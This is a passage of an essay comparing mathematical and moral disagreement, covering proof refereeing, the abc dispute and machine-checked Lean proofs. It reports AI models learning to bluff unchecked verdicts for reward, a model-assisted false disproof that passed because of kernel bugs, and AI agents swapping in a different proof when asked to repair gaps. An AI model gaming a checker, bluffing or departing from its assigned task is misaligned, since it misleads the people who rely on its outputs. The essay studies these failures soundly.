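The conclusion is correct and appears in calculus textbooks, but 73% of the mathematicians judged the argument invalid and 27% valid. The usual objection was that the argument assumes that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit, which is not true in general. When Inglis and colleagues showed this objection to those who had accepted the argument, most did not change their minds.

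The step holds in this case, and a careful author could justify it in a few lines. The mathematicians mostly disagreed about whether the author was entitled to leave those lines out. This is a dispute about standards of writing, and adding the lines would end it. It is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems against the idea that mathematicians agree about proof.

Keith Weber and Jennifer Czocher reported more agreement in *On Mathematicians' Disagreements on What Constitutes a Proof* (2019). They asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but strongly agreed that the arguments using ordinary methods were valid. Those who judged the unusual arguments also expected colleagues to disagree with their judgments. So mathematicians are fairly good at predicting which arguments they will disagree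 about.

A short argument in a questionnaire is much easier to check than a research paper. In *Why and How Mathematicians Read Proofs* (2014), Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos and Keith Weber surveyed 118 mathematicians at leading American departments. The mathematicians said they usually read published proofs for ideas, not to check that they were correct, and that they considered the reputation of the author and the journal. They said that refereeing a paper was very different. If so, a journal's referees may be the last people who set out to find mistakes in it. An earlier survey of journal editors, by Christian Geist, Benedikt Löwe and Bart Van Kerkhove (2010), suggested that even referees do not always check every proof in detail.

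Referees also have to decide how much a mistake matters. First Proof, a 2026 project that tested AI systems on ten hard research problems, had human referees grade the answers on a four-level scale from essentially flawless to rejected. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that two or three people refereed each problem without knowing which system had written the answers. The organisers counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix. Scientific American notes that journals commonly apply the same standard, but it calls the threshold "somewhat murky", and some of the answers were borderline.

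A referee who says a proof is "probably easy to patch" is predicting what would happen if somebody tried. She is relying on judgement, much as a member of the panel on broken promises does. But the author may try to patch the proof and find that he can't, and she would then recognise that her prediction was wrong.

### The theorem that was false

Around 1990, Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a proof that a certain kind of algebraic object can describe any space, if we ignore differences that stretching and bending can remove. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a paper arguing that the theorem was false because these objects cannot describe even the surface of an ordinary ball. Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, continued to believe the theorem until the autumn of 2013.

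Voevodsky described the episode in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014). Simpson had a counterexample but could not say which step of the proof was wrong, so the mistake might have been in the counterexample. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. They also had strong reputations. Other mathematicians came to doubt the theorem and stopped using it, but nobody challenged the two men.

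Voevodsky had an even more worrying experience with a paper of his own from the early 1990s. Several groups had studied it in seminars and used it in their work without noticing an error. In 1999 and 2000 he lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky then discovered that a key lemma was false as stated. He proved a weaker one that was enough for all the applications. He concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if a trusted author wrote it and it resembles arguments they know to be correct.

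Mathematicians avoided relying on the doubtful theorem during those fifteen years, so the error was not universal and the damage was limited. But they were cautious because Simpson had challenged the theorem, and nobody raised a similar challenge in the seminars on the other paper. People eventually found these mistakes, and nobody can say how many similar ones are still in print.

### The proof that exhausted its referees

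Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that equal balls cannot be packed more densely than in the pyramid arrangement greengrocers use for oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, part of it joint work with his student Samuel Ferguson. The full proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data.

The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the subject's leading journals, gave Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of twelve referees. After four years, the head of the panel reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal published the proof anyway, in shorter form, in 2005.

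The referees had found no serious mistake, so Hales had no objection to answer. He organised a project to write a formal proof rather than look for more patient readers, and the project finished in 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the formal proof took about 20 years of human work and is about 500,000 lines long. During the project, he and his colleagues published a list of corrections to the original proof.

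The referees' 99% confidence turned out to be justified. This is unusual evidence about expert judgement, because the experts stated their confidence before a separate check settled whether they were right. Nobody could run such a check on a panel's moral judgements about broken promises.

### Fourteen years of the abc conjecture

The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers a and b with no common factor, and their sum c. Multiply together the different primes that divide a, b or c, using each only once, and call the result d. For 7 + 9 = 16 the primes are 2, 3 and 7, so d is 42, which is larger than c. For 3 + 125 = 128 they are 2, 3 and 5, so d is only 30, much smaller than c. The conjecture states that cases like the second are rare. More exactly, for every ε > 0, only finitely many such sums satisfy

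c > d¹⁺ᵋ

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, posted four long papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture using what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. Few mathematicians could follow them. In November, O'Neil argued that the conjecture had not been proved, because Mochizuki had not yet convinced other mathematicians.

Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix went to Kyoto in March 2018 to discuss the papers with Mochizuki, then wrote a manuscript locating the problem in Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. Mochizuki's argument uses several copies of the same mathematical objects and distinguishes them with labels. Scholze and Stix argued that the labels make no mathematical difference, and that without them the argument does not yield the required inequality. Mochizuki answered that removing the labels had turned his theory into a different one. The papers appeared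 in 2021 in a journal run by his institute. He was the journal's chief editor but took no part in handling them.

The dispute continued after publication. Mochizuki (2025), in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, maintains that the theory has passed peer review and that mathematicians have verified it "countless times". He complains that Scholze and Stix never published their manuscript in a journal, never stated precisely how their simplified version relates to the original, and have refused his offers of further discussion. According to him, they merely say they are confident that restoring the details would make no difference.

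Mochizuki has a point about the burden of proof. Someone who refutes a simplified argument needs to show that the simplification left out nothing important. But O'Neil's principle puts the burden on Mochizuki, since he is claiming a theorem and many capable readers still cannot see why the crucial step follows. He also dismisses another mathematician's work on the subject, partly because its author has not published in the relevant fields and so, in his view, is not a professional in them. If the only qualified judges are people who have mastered IUT, and those who master it mostly accept it, outsiders can learn little from their agreement.

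A group of mathematicians has since tried to settle the question with the proof assistant Lean. ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA* (2026) describes the project as a collaboration between researchers in Japan, the Netherlands and Canada. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) summarises the project's interim report of July 2026. Many members still find it unclear how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. In particular, the papers do not clearly explain why two calculations are "tautologically equivalent", as Mochizuki holds. The members have suspended judgement because they cannot tell whether the proof has a gap or they have not understood it deeply enough.

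Mochizuki is working on a formal version too. His April progress report, *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026), presents Lean as a tool for communication as well as verification and includes a code skeleton for the disputed step. The skeleton leaves out the parts that a checker would need, so it cannot yet settle whether the step is correct. But it commits him to saying what those parts are, which he had not done to his critics' satisfaction in years of arguing in prose.

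### Eight hours of the Riemann draft

Alessandro Masullo spent twelve years on a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns functions that govern how primes are distributed. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had been reading it closely for months. Masullo was due to spend a year at Stanford polishing the text while more people read it. The Anthropic proof came out on 20 November 2026. Vakil (2026) posted Masullo's draft the same day in *Hurried Announcement*, emphasising that it was all human work. Vakil wrote that the draft was "so far looking good" and that he had great faith in Conrad's judgement.

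About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). According to IANS (2026), he said the problems would have to be resolved before mathematicians could accept the proof.

The draft was unfinished, and Conrad's comments were still being incorporated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Masullo considered it far from ready. The Taiwanese journalist 羅 (2026), in *12年手寫940頁 人類版黎曼證明遭挑錯*, adds that Chapter 13, which was supposed to derive the conclusion, was only a placeholder, as the mathematical physicist John Baez had pointed out. The episode therefore doesn't show that AI models read better than Conrad, but it does show how little time and effort it now takes to look for mistakes. Voevodsky's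 seminar readers had little reason to check a trusted author line by line, but anyone can now ask a model to do so.

Baez also noticed that some AI agents assigned to repair the gaps in Masullo's draft switched partway through to the Anthropic proof, which would establish the conclusion without filling the gaps. Mathematicians did not excuse the gaps just because the generalised hypothesis turned out to be true. Similarly, 73% of the mathematicians in the calculus study rejected an argument for a result they all knew to be correct. People who debate moral questions find it harder to judge an argument separately from its conclusions, since they can often assess its premises only by considering whether those conclusions seem right.

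### How a dispute ends

A mathematical dispute usually ends when somebody identifies the doubtful step and both sides agree on what would repair it. The calculus argument needs a reason for exchanging a limit and an integral. Voevodsky's false lemma had to be replaced with a weaker one that still supported the applications. In both cases, an opponent could recognise a successful repair even if he had hoped there would be none.

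Mathematicians sometimes settle a dispute without finding the faulty step. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis describe American and Japanese topologists who announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. Then a third group obtained the American result by another proof, and the Japanese group withdrew to reconsider. The third group's result was evidence rather than a vote, because the group had done its own calculation, which could have come out either way.

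Moral philosophy also has experts, criticism and revision. Judith Jarvis Thomson spent decades on the case of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. She had argued that he may divert it, but she changed her mind in *Turning the Trolley* (2008) after considering a bystander who could also divert it onto himself. She argued that if this bystander would not give up his own life to save the five, he may not take someone else's, and that we cannot expect him to give up his own. She concluded that the original bystander must not divert the trolley.

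Thomson did not ignore criticism, and her argument is clear enough for opponents to identify the step they reject, which is the inference that the bystander may not impose on somebody else a sacrifice he would refuse to make himself. The trolley dispute is therefore clearer than the one about Corollary 3.12, where the two sides cannot agree on whether they are discussing the same argument. Yet most philosophers still think the bystander may divert the trolley. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 63% favoured diverting it and 13% opposed it.

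| | Calculus argument | abc dispute | Trolley dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can both sides point to the disputed step? | Yes | Yes, the derivation of Corollary 3.12 | Yes |
| Do they agree on what the step says? | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Do they agree on what would repair it? | Yes, though not on whether it needs repair | Only if somebody can write it out formally | No |
| Do they agree on who can judge? | Yes | No | No |

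Moral debate most clearly lacks an agreed way to resolve doubts about a step in an argument. If a mathematician doubts a step in a proof, the author can break it into smaller steps, and if the proof is sound, they will eventually reach rules they both already accept. Thomson can support her step with another principle or imagined case, but a philosopher who doubts the step can doubt that too, and nothing guarantees that they will reach a moral claim they share.

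Counterexamples also have less force in ethics than in mathematics. Once mathematicians accepted Simpson's reasoning about the ball, they had to give up the theorem. In ethics, people regularly keep a principle and accept its consequences. Someone who believes in saving the greatest number can hear about the surgeon and the man in Room 306 and reply that the surgeon should operate. Most of us find that reply appalling, but he has not contradicted himself.

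Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), found that the order in which professional philosophers read moral scenarios affected their verdicts about as much as it affected other people's. Mathematicians can also err through carelessness and deference, as Voevodsky's seminars showed, but they were able to correct his lemma once somebody checked it. A philosopher who learns that the order of the scenarios swayed her knows that something has gone wrong, but she still doesn't know whether to keep her verdict or the one she would have reached in a different order.

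The abc dispute shows that mathematicians can also trade accusations about competence for years, but a complete formal proof could still end the dispute. If Mochizuki or Project LANA produces one from the usual axioms, his critics will have to accept that the conjecture follows, unless they can show that the code states the wrong theorem. If nobody produces one, the dispute could continue indefinitely, because failing to formalise an argument does not refute it. Formalising Thomson's argument would be far easier, but it would do little to persuade her opponents, who already know which premise they reject.

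## Machine-checked proof and how machines learn mathematics

A formal proof could end the abc dispute, but until recently formal proofs took far too long to write for most theorems. AI models have quickly changed this. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. formalised the prime number theorem with an AI system that people had to guide whenever it got stuck. Hales reports that by March 2026 the company had formalised the proof of the best way to pack balls in 24 dimensions, in about 500,000 lines of code. Models also find new proofs. According to a timeline published by Lean, Google DeepMind announced in May that its system AlphaProof Nexus had proved nine results on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

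Machines have become good at mathematics, a subject whose facts nobody can observe. Whether this is encouraging for moral learning depends on what corrected their mistakes as they learned.

### Learning from attempts

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, including textbooks, research papers and solved exercises. After this stage, called pretraining, it can write passable mathematics, with plenty of mistakes. Its trainers then give it problems, have it write several answers to each, and score the answers with an automatic check. They use this score, called the verifiable reward, to adjust the model to make it more likely to write answers like the successful ones.

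In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) use a common version of this method, called GRPO, which compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = reward for the answer − average reward in the group

Suppose a model has to find two primes whose product is 8,051. It writes eight answers, and two of them give the correct pair, 83 × 97. Right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives each right answer an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so training makes 83 × 97 more likely and the wrong answers less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

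Pretraining matters so much because a model needs human mathematics to get its first successes. A random string of symbols almost never proves a theorem, whereas AlphaZero could start from random moves because somebody wins every game of Go.

### Three ways to check an answer

| Check | What it examines | How a mistake can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a known final answer | The last line | Bad reasoning happens to end in the right number |
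| A model that grades written proofs | The whole argument, as prose | The grader overlooks a gap |
| A proof assistant | Every step, as code | The software has a bug, or the code states the wrong theorem |

Matching final answers is easy, but it works only when somebody already knows the answer, and it can reward bad reasoning. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but crossing out both threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong. Over many problems, a bad method usually produces enough wrong answers for training to discourage it, even though only the answers are checked.

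When a problem requires a proof, there is no final answer to match. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained both to write proofs and to find faults in them. Because graders sometimes report faults that aren't there, the team added a second check that the reported faults were real. They also rewarded the model for finding and fixing problems in its own proofs before submitting them. To improve the grader on harder proofs, they used more computation for grading and took the results as new labels, without human annotation. The model did well on competition problems.

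Language models learned much of their mathematics from these two weaker checks. A learner can therefore become good at a subject even if the check lets some mistakes through, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to teach morality with imperfect judges. But the answer keys were nearly always right, because mathematicians had worked out the answers by methods that other people could check. And anyone who suspects that a grader has passed a bad proof can in principle write the proof out formally to find out whether it is valid.

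A check can also teach a model to bluff if it can confirm one verdict but not the other. Bottman and Oblomkov asked models whether short computer programs were correct. A model that answered "buggy" had to supply an input on which the program failed, and it earned a reward r if the input worked. A model that answered "correct" always earned b, because nothing tested that answer. If a model finds a working input with probability p, then on a buggy program it earns pr on average by trying and b for certain by bluffing. So trying should survive when

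pr/b > 1

The prediction held up well. In seven sets of conditions, covering logic puzzles, programs and school mathematics, no run above this threshold ended in near-total bluffing, though some moved towards it at first. Well below the threshold, models mostly bluffed. On one set of puzzles, a simple test of a bluffing model's internal activity could still pick out the true answers, so the model had not simply lost the ability to tell which answers were true. Raising the reward for honesty did not always help. When pr/b was 3, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

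Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately left the answer "correct" unchecked to imitate ordinary software testing, which can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right. A formal proof, by contrast, can certify that a claim is true.

### What Lean's kernel does

Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013. Users write a theorem and its proof as code, and much of the software fills in routine steps. Nobody has to trust this part, because a small program called the kernel checks each step it produces against a fixed set of rules, as the clerk did with the proof about even numbers. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it makes no difference how anyone found the proof.

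An author who is stuck on a step can write "sorry" in its place, and Lean will check the rest but warn that the proof is incomplete. Most authors build on Mathlib, a shared library that human experts check. According to Hales, it contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, written by more than 700 people.

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, is one of the best-known advocates of formal proof. In November 2026 he published four questions to ask about any theorem that Lean is said to have checked, especially if an AI model wrote the code. They appear in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

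1. Does the formal statement match the intended one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it rely on a bug in Lean?

### Fermat's theorem with zero allowed

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a short piece of code that seems to state it. In ordinary notation it reads:

For all a, b, c and n in ℕ, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

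The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a statement can be well formed and false, but the kernel would reject any attempted proof.

A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be more dangerous. Suppose the author had required a, b and c to be odd. Then aⁿ + bⁿ, the sum of two odd numbers, would be even, while cⁿ would be odd, so the two could never be equal. Lean would accept this two-line proof, and a careless reader might mistake it for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

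An expert would notice either mistake at once, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is even harder to read. Groups describe symmetry, and the theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Most of these building blocks belong to infinite families, but 26, called sporadic groups, do not. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced a formal proof of about 43.1 million lines.

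The published proof needed repairs. Most of the problems were minor, such as typographical errors, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for one important step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and say they avoided it by using a different argument. Voevodsky worried about mistakes that readers had missed. Axiom's count is a rare tally of such mistakes in one very long proof, and none of them was fatal.

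Somebody would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions to know exactly what Axiom's code proves. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He thought the proof itself was the strongest evidence that the statement was right. This is reasonable up to a point. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But if a definition were loose enough to admit groups that don't belong, the theorem would be easier to prove, and the kernel would not detect the error.

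### Code that comes with a paper

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them in less than 24 hours. Buzzard attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and notes that none of the three came with Lean code.

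About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, but for around 38 of them the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, while its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but readers could easily assume that Lean has checked any paper that comes with Lean code.

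People make this kind of mistake about their own work too. The owner of a small website applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind its pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that 13 statements on the site went beyond what the files proved.

### Compiling and comparing

Compiling the code mostly requires a big enough computer. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its models had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Buzzard tried to compile the code, which ran to more than 13 million lines, and quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

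The code compiled. In the Xena Project's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard, who had a five-year grant to formalise a more modern proof, congratulated Anthropic. He said mathematicians had learned essentially nothing about the theorem from the work, since he had already been 99.9% sure it was true. He thought it showed that machines would soon be able to check new research as people produced it.

Code can compile and still prove something other than what it appears to prove. Programmers can define their own terms, so somebody could give "prime" an unusual meaning and then prove a familiar-looking theorem about it. Lean's documentation describes a tool called Comparator that guards against this. Someone writes a short, trusted file that states the theorem without its proof, and lists the axioms that the proof may use. Comparator then checks whether the untrusted code proves exactly that theorem from those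 axioms. People still have to read the trusted file, but they can ignore any definitions in the code that the statement doesn't use.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

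On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof, written with AI assistance, that Lean accepted because of a bug in its kernel. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that when the kernel processed a certain kind of definition, part of the definition was lost before the kernel checked it. Kiran Gopinathan soon reduced the method to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of his report.

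A second checker, nanoda, had also accepted Kumar's code. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda independently, in a different programming language, so that it would be unlikely to share Lean's mistakes. But nanoda had an unrelated bug, which was gone from its current version but still present in the week-old version that accepted the code. The false disproof exploited both Lean's bug and nanoda's. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

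The kernel's false-accept rate had been close to zero for proofs by people who were trying to be right. That does not guarantee a low rate for a model that makes a huge number of attempts, because the model earns the same reward whenever the kernel accepts one, whether it has found a proof or a bug.

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected an error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through. He compared using an independent checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't work when the first one breaks down.

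De Moura was more hopeful, because the false disproof had needed two separate bugs. He also reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had since used a specialised cybersecurity AI model to look for other mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught every mistake the model found. This is a good answer to Paulson, provided people keep their checkers up to date.

By October Lean came with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Anthropic's Claude models wrote under close human supervision. The models also wrote a proof that con-leche cannot accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. The compiler used to build con-leche might still have a bug, so a colleague of de Moura's used AI to translate the kernel into another programming language, producing a version called con-ron. Lean's official kernel checked the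 proof about con-leche, so those two kernels are not completely independent. But a false theorem would now have to get past several quite different programs.

### A wrong proof with correct code

When a theorem comes with both a written proof and Lean code, readers may assume that Lean has checked the written proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show why this is a mistake. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that

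p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Setting x to 0 exposes the error, because p(0) is 1 and the product is −1. They asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean. It used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced code that compiled. The theorem was true all along, but anyone who took the code as a check on the written proof would have trusted a bad argument.

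The same thing can happen on a much larger scale. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean code. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives, while the corresponding theorem in the code needs five. For another estimate, the code proves a different bound by a different argument.

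Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean code of this kind shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, also have little doubt about the result, though they call the written proof mostly incomprehensible. The mismatch matters to mathematicians who want to use a lemma from the paper, because Lean may have checked only a weaker version of that lemma.

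Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than working out whether any given computer program will ever stop, a problem that no program can solve. Their argument concerns the worst cases, so it gives little reason to doubt that experts can tell what a short, carefully written statement means.

### Seventeen million lines

The Anthropic proof of the Riemann hypothesis could not have this kind of mismatch because, as Torres points out, it came without a written proof. Levent Alpöge, the mathematician who released it, had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. He decided not to publish a prose version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. Volunteers who unpacked the code counted about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, with no comments.

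Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, began posting results the same day. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that every file compiled and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda accepted the whole proof in under half an hour. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered no to Buzzard's question about bugs and yes to all the others. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had compared the statement, and several kernels had accepted the proof. The kernels checked an exported copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

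The communities declared their "full confidence" in the proof. At the time, according to Maier, nobody could explain it from beginning to end, and Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of it.

In 1979 De Millo, Lipton and Perlis doubted that people could trust proofs too long and dull for anyone to read, but they were wrong about this proof. Thurston and Rav have better grounds for complaint, since nobody has yet learned a method from a proof that no one understands. Avigad and colleagues share their concern, and warn that rushing to formalise mathematics could do lasting damage if it produces libraries that nobody uses.

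### The lines that people still have to read

Somebody did have to confirm that the 17 million lines were about the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function, written ζ, encodes the prime numbers, and the hypothesis concerns the points where it equals zero. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's statement is:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any n in ℕ, then the real part of s is ½.

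The condition with n excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, where mathematicians already know ζ is zero. It uses n + 1 because ℕ starts at 0, the detail that caused the error in Buzzard's version of Fermat's theorem. The condition s ≠ 1 is a precaution. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns ζ a value there.

People wrote this statement before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, which appeared in July 2025, so they could not have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's proof. Experts in Lean and in number theory have also examined it. In pengowray's *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, two files make up "the whole claim". To learn what Alpöge proved, a reader can study those files and the Mathlib definitions they use, and rely on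 the kernels to check the other 175,185 files.

Human judgement is still needed to decide whether a formal statement means what its author intended, because no kernel can check that. It is also needed for the axioms, but nearly all Lean proofs share those. The statement is short enough for people to examine closely, and mathematicians who disagree about whether the hypothesis is true can still agree that it is stated correctly.

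The formal version of Gewirth's moral argument is also short enough to read. A reader could check that each premise matches exactly what Gewirth meant, but would still have to decide whether to believe the premises.

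## How axioms are justified, and how moral principles are

Mathematicians also have premises that they cannot prove. Most rely on the standard axioms of set theory, called ZFC after Ernst Zermelo, Abraham Fraenkel and the axiom of choice. A set is a collection of things. Mathematicians can construct numbers, functions and shapes out of sets, so a short list of axioms about sets supports nearly everything they prove.

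Some of these axioms seem too obvious to mention, such as the axiom that sets with the same members are the same set. Others are larger claims. The axiom of infinity states that an infinite set exists, and the power set axiom states that all the subsets of any set form a set.

An axiom can seem obvious and still be false. In the 1890s Gottlob Frege relied on an axiom which implied that, for any property, there is a set of exactly the things that have it. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the sets that aren't members of themselves. Frege's axiom implies that they form a set, but that set would be a member of itself if and only if it wasn't, which is a contradiction. ZFC avoids this paradox by letting people use a property only to pick out members of a set they already have.

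### Obvious axioms and useful ones

In 1947 Kurt Gödel described two ways to support a new axiom, which philosophers now call intrinsic and extrinsic justification. An axiom has intrinsic justification if it seems obvious or belongs to the concept of a set. Gödel thought that certain axioms about very large sets "only unfold the content of the concept of set". An axiom has extrinsic justification if it has good consequences. Gödel especially meant "verifiable" consequences, which people can also prove without the axiom, but with much more difficulty (McCallum 2014, *Intrinsic Justifications for Large-Cardinal Axioms*). He thought some axioms might be so fruitful that mathematicians would have to accept them "in the same sense as any well-established physical theory".

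Russell had reached a similar view forty years earlier. He had hoped to derive mathematics from laws of logic that nobody could doubt, but he needed axioms, such as the axiom of infinity, that hardly anyone found self-evident. In 1907 he wrote that we believe axioms "because we can see that their consequences are true". Nobody relies on ZFC to believe that 7 + 5 = 12, and if ZFC turned out to imply that 7 + 5 = 13, we would give up ZFC.

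Ash and Clarke-Doane identify Russell's method with reflective equilibrium, which moral philosophers associate with John Rawls. Someone using this method adjusts principles and judgements about cases until they fit each other. In ethics, the data are judgements about cases and the axioms are principles. A person may give up a principle that conflicts with a firm judgement, or a judgement that conflicts with a principle explaining many other judgements.

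Intrinsic justification is hard to use when people disagree. Heron, in *Set-theoretic justification and the theoretical virtues*, notes that the philosopher Geoffrey Hellman finds the power set axiom self-evident, while the logician Solomon Feferman finds its denial self-evident. Appealing to the concept of a set may not help either. Barton, Ternullo and Venturi (2020), in *On Forms of Justification in Set Theory*, describe four conceptions of sets that mathematicians have held, and argue that these support different axioms. On the most popular, the iterative conception, each set is formed from sets formed at earlier stages. But mathematicians fully worked out this conception only after they had chosen most of the axioms it is now supposed to justify.

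Even when people agree on a concept, its meaning does not settle what exists or which cases it covers. Suppose it is part of the meaning of "set" that no set contains itself. Ash and Clarke-Doane argue that there might still be "shmets", which are just like sets except that some of them contain themselves. Moral concepts have the same limitation. It may be part of the meaning of "murder" that murder is wrong, but a doctor considering ending a patient's life still has to find out whether it would be murder.

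Penelope Maddy concludes that extrinsic reasons, often treated as the "poor cousins" of intrinsic ones, may be the more important kind. Mary Tiles objects that it is circular to support the axioms of set theory by pointing to the mathematics that follows from them, because set theory is supposed to provide the foundations of mathematics. The circularity is a problem only for someone who expects the axioms to supply our first reason for trusting arithmetic, and Russell had already given up that hope.

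William Tait's objection is harder to answer. He argues that an axiom could be extremely useful and still be false of the sets people had in mind. For example, geometers find it very useful to add points at infinity, where parallel lines meet, but this is no reason to think ordinary Euclidean space contains such points.

### Replacement

The axiom of replacement, which lets mathematicians swap each member of a set for something else and still have a set, shows why extrinsic reasons matter. Mathematicians can describe an infinite sequence that starts with the set of whole numbers, where each later set is the set of all subsets of the one before. The power set axiom guarantees that each set in this sequence exists, but without replacement, nobody can prove that a set contains them all.

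Not everyone finds Replacement obvious. George Boolos, who wrote an influential account of the iterative conception, denied that the conception supports every case of the axiom. He also thought that one enormous infinite number, whose existence follows from ZFC, probably does not exist.

But mathematicians need the axiom of replacement for results about much smaller things. In 1971 Harvey Friedman showed that a claim about infinite games cannot be proved from the other axioms of ZFC. Four years later Donald Martin proved it using replacement.

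Recent work also provides some evidence that the axiom of replacement is safe. Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, used Lean to prove that ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) is consistent, assuming only Lean's basic rules and the principle that every statement is either true or false. If those assumptions are consistent, so is ZF. This should reassure anyone who already trusts Lean's rules, though a consistent axiom can still be false.

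### Choice and the doubled ball

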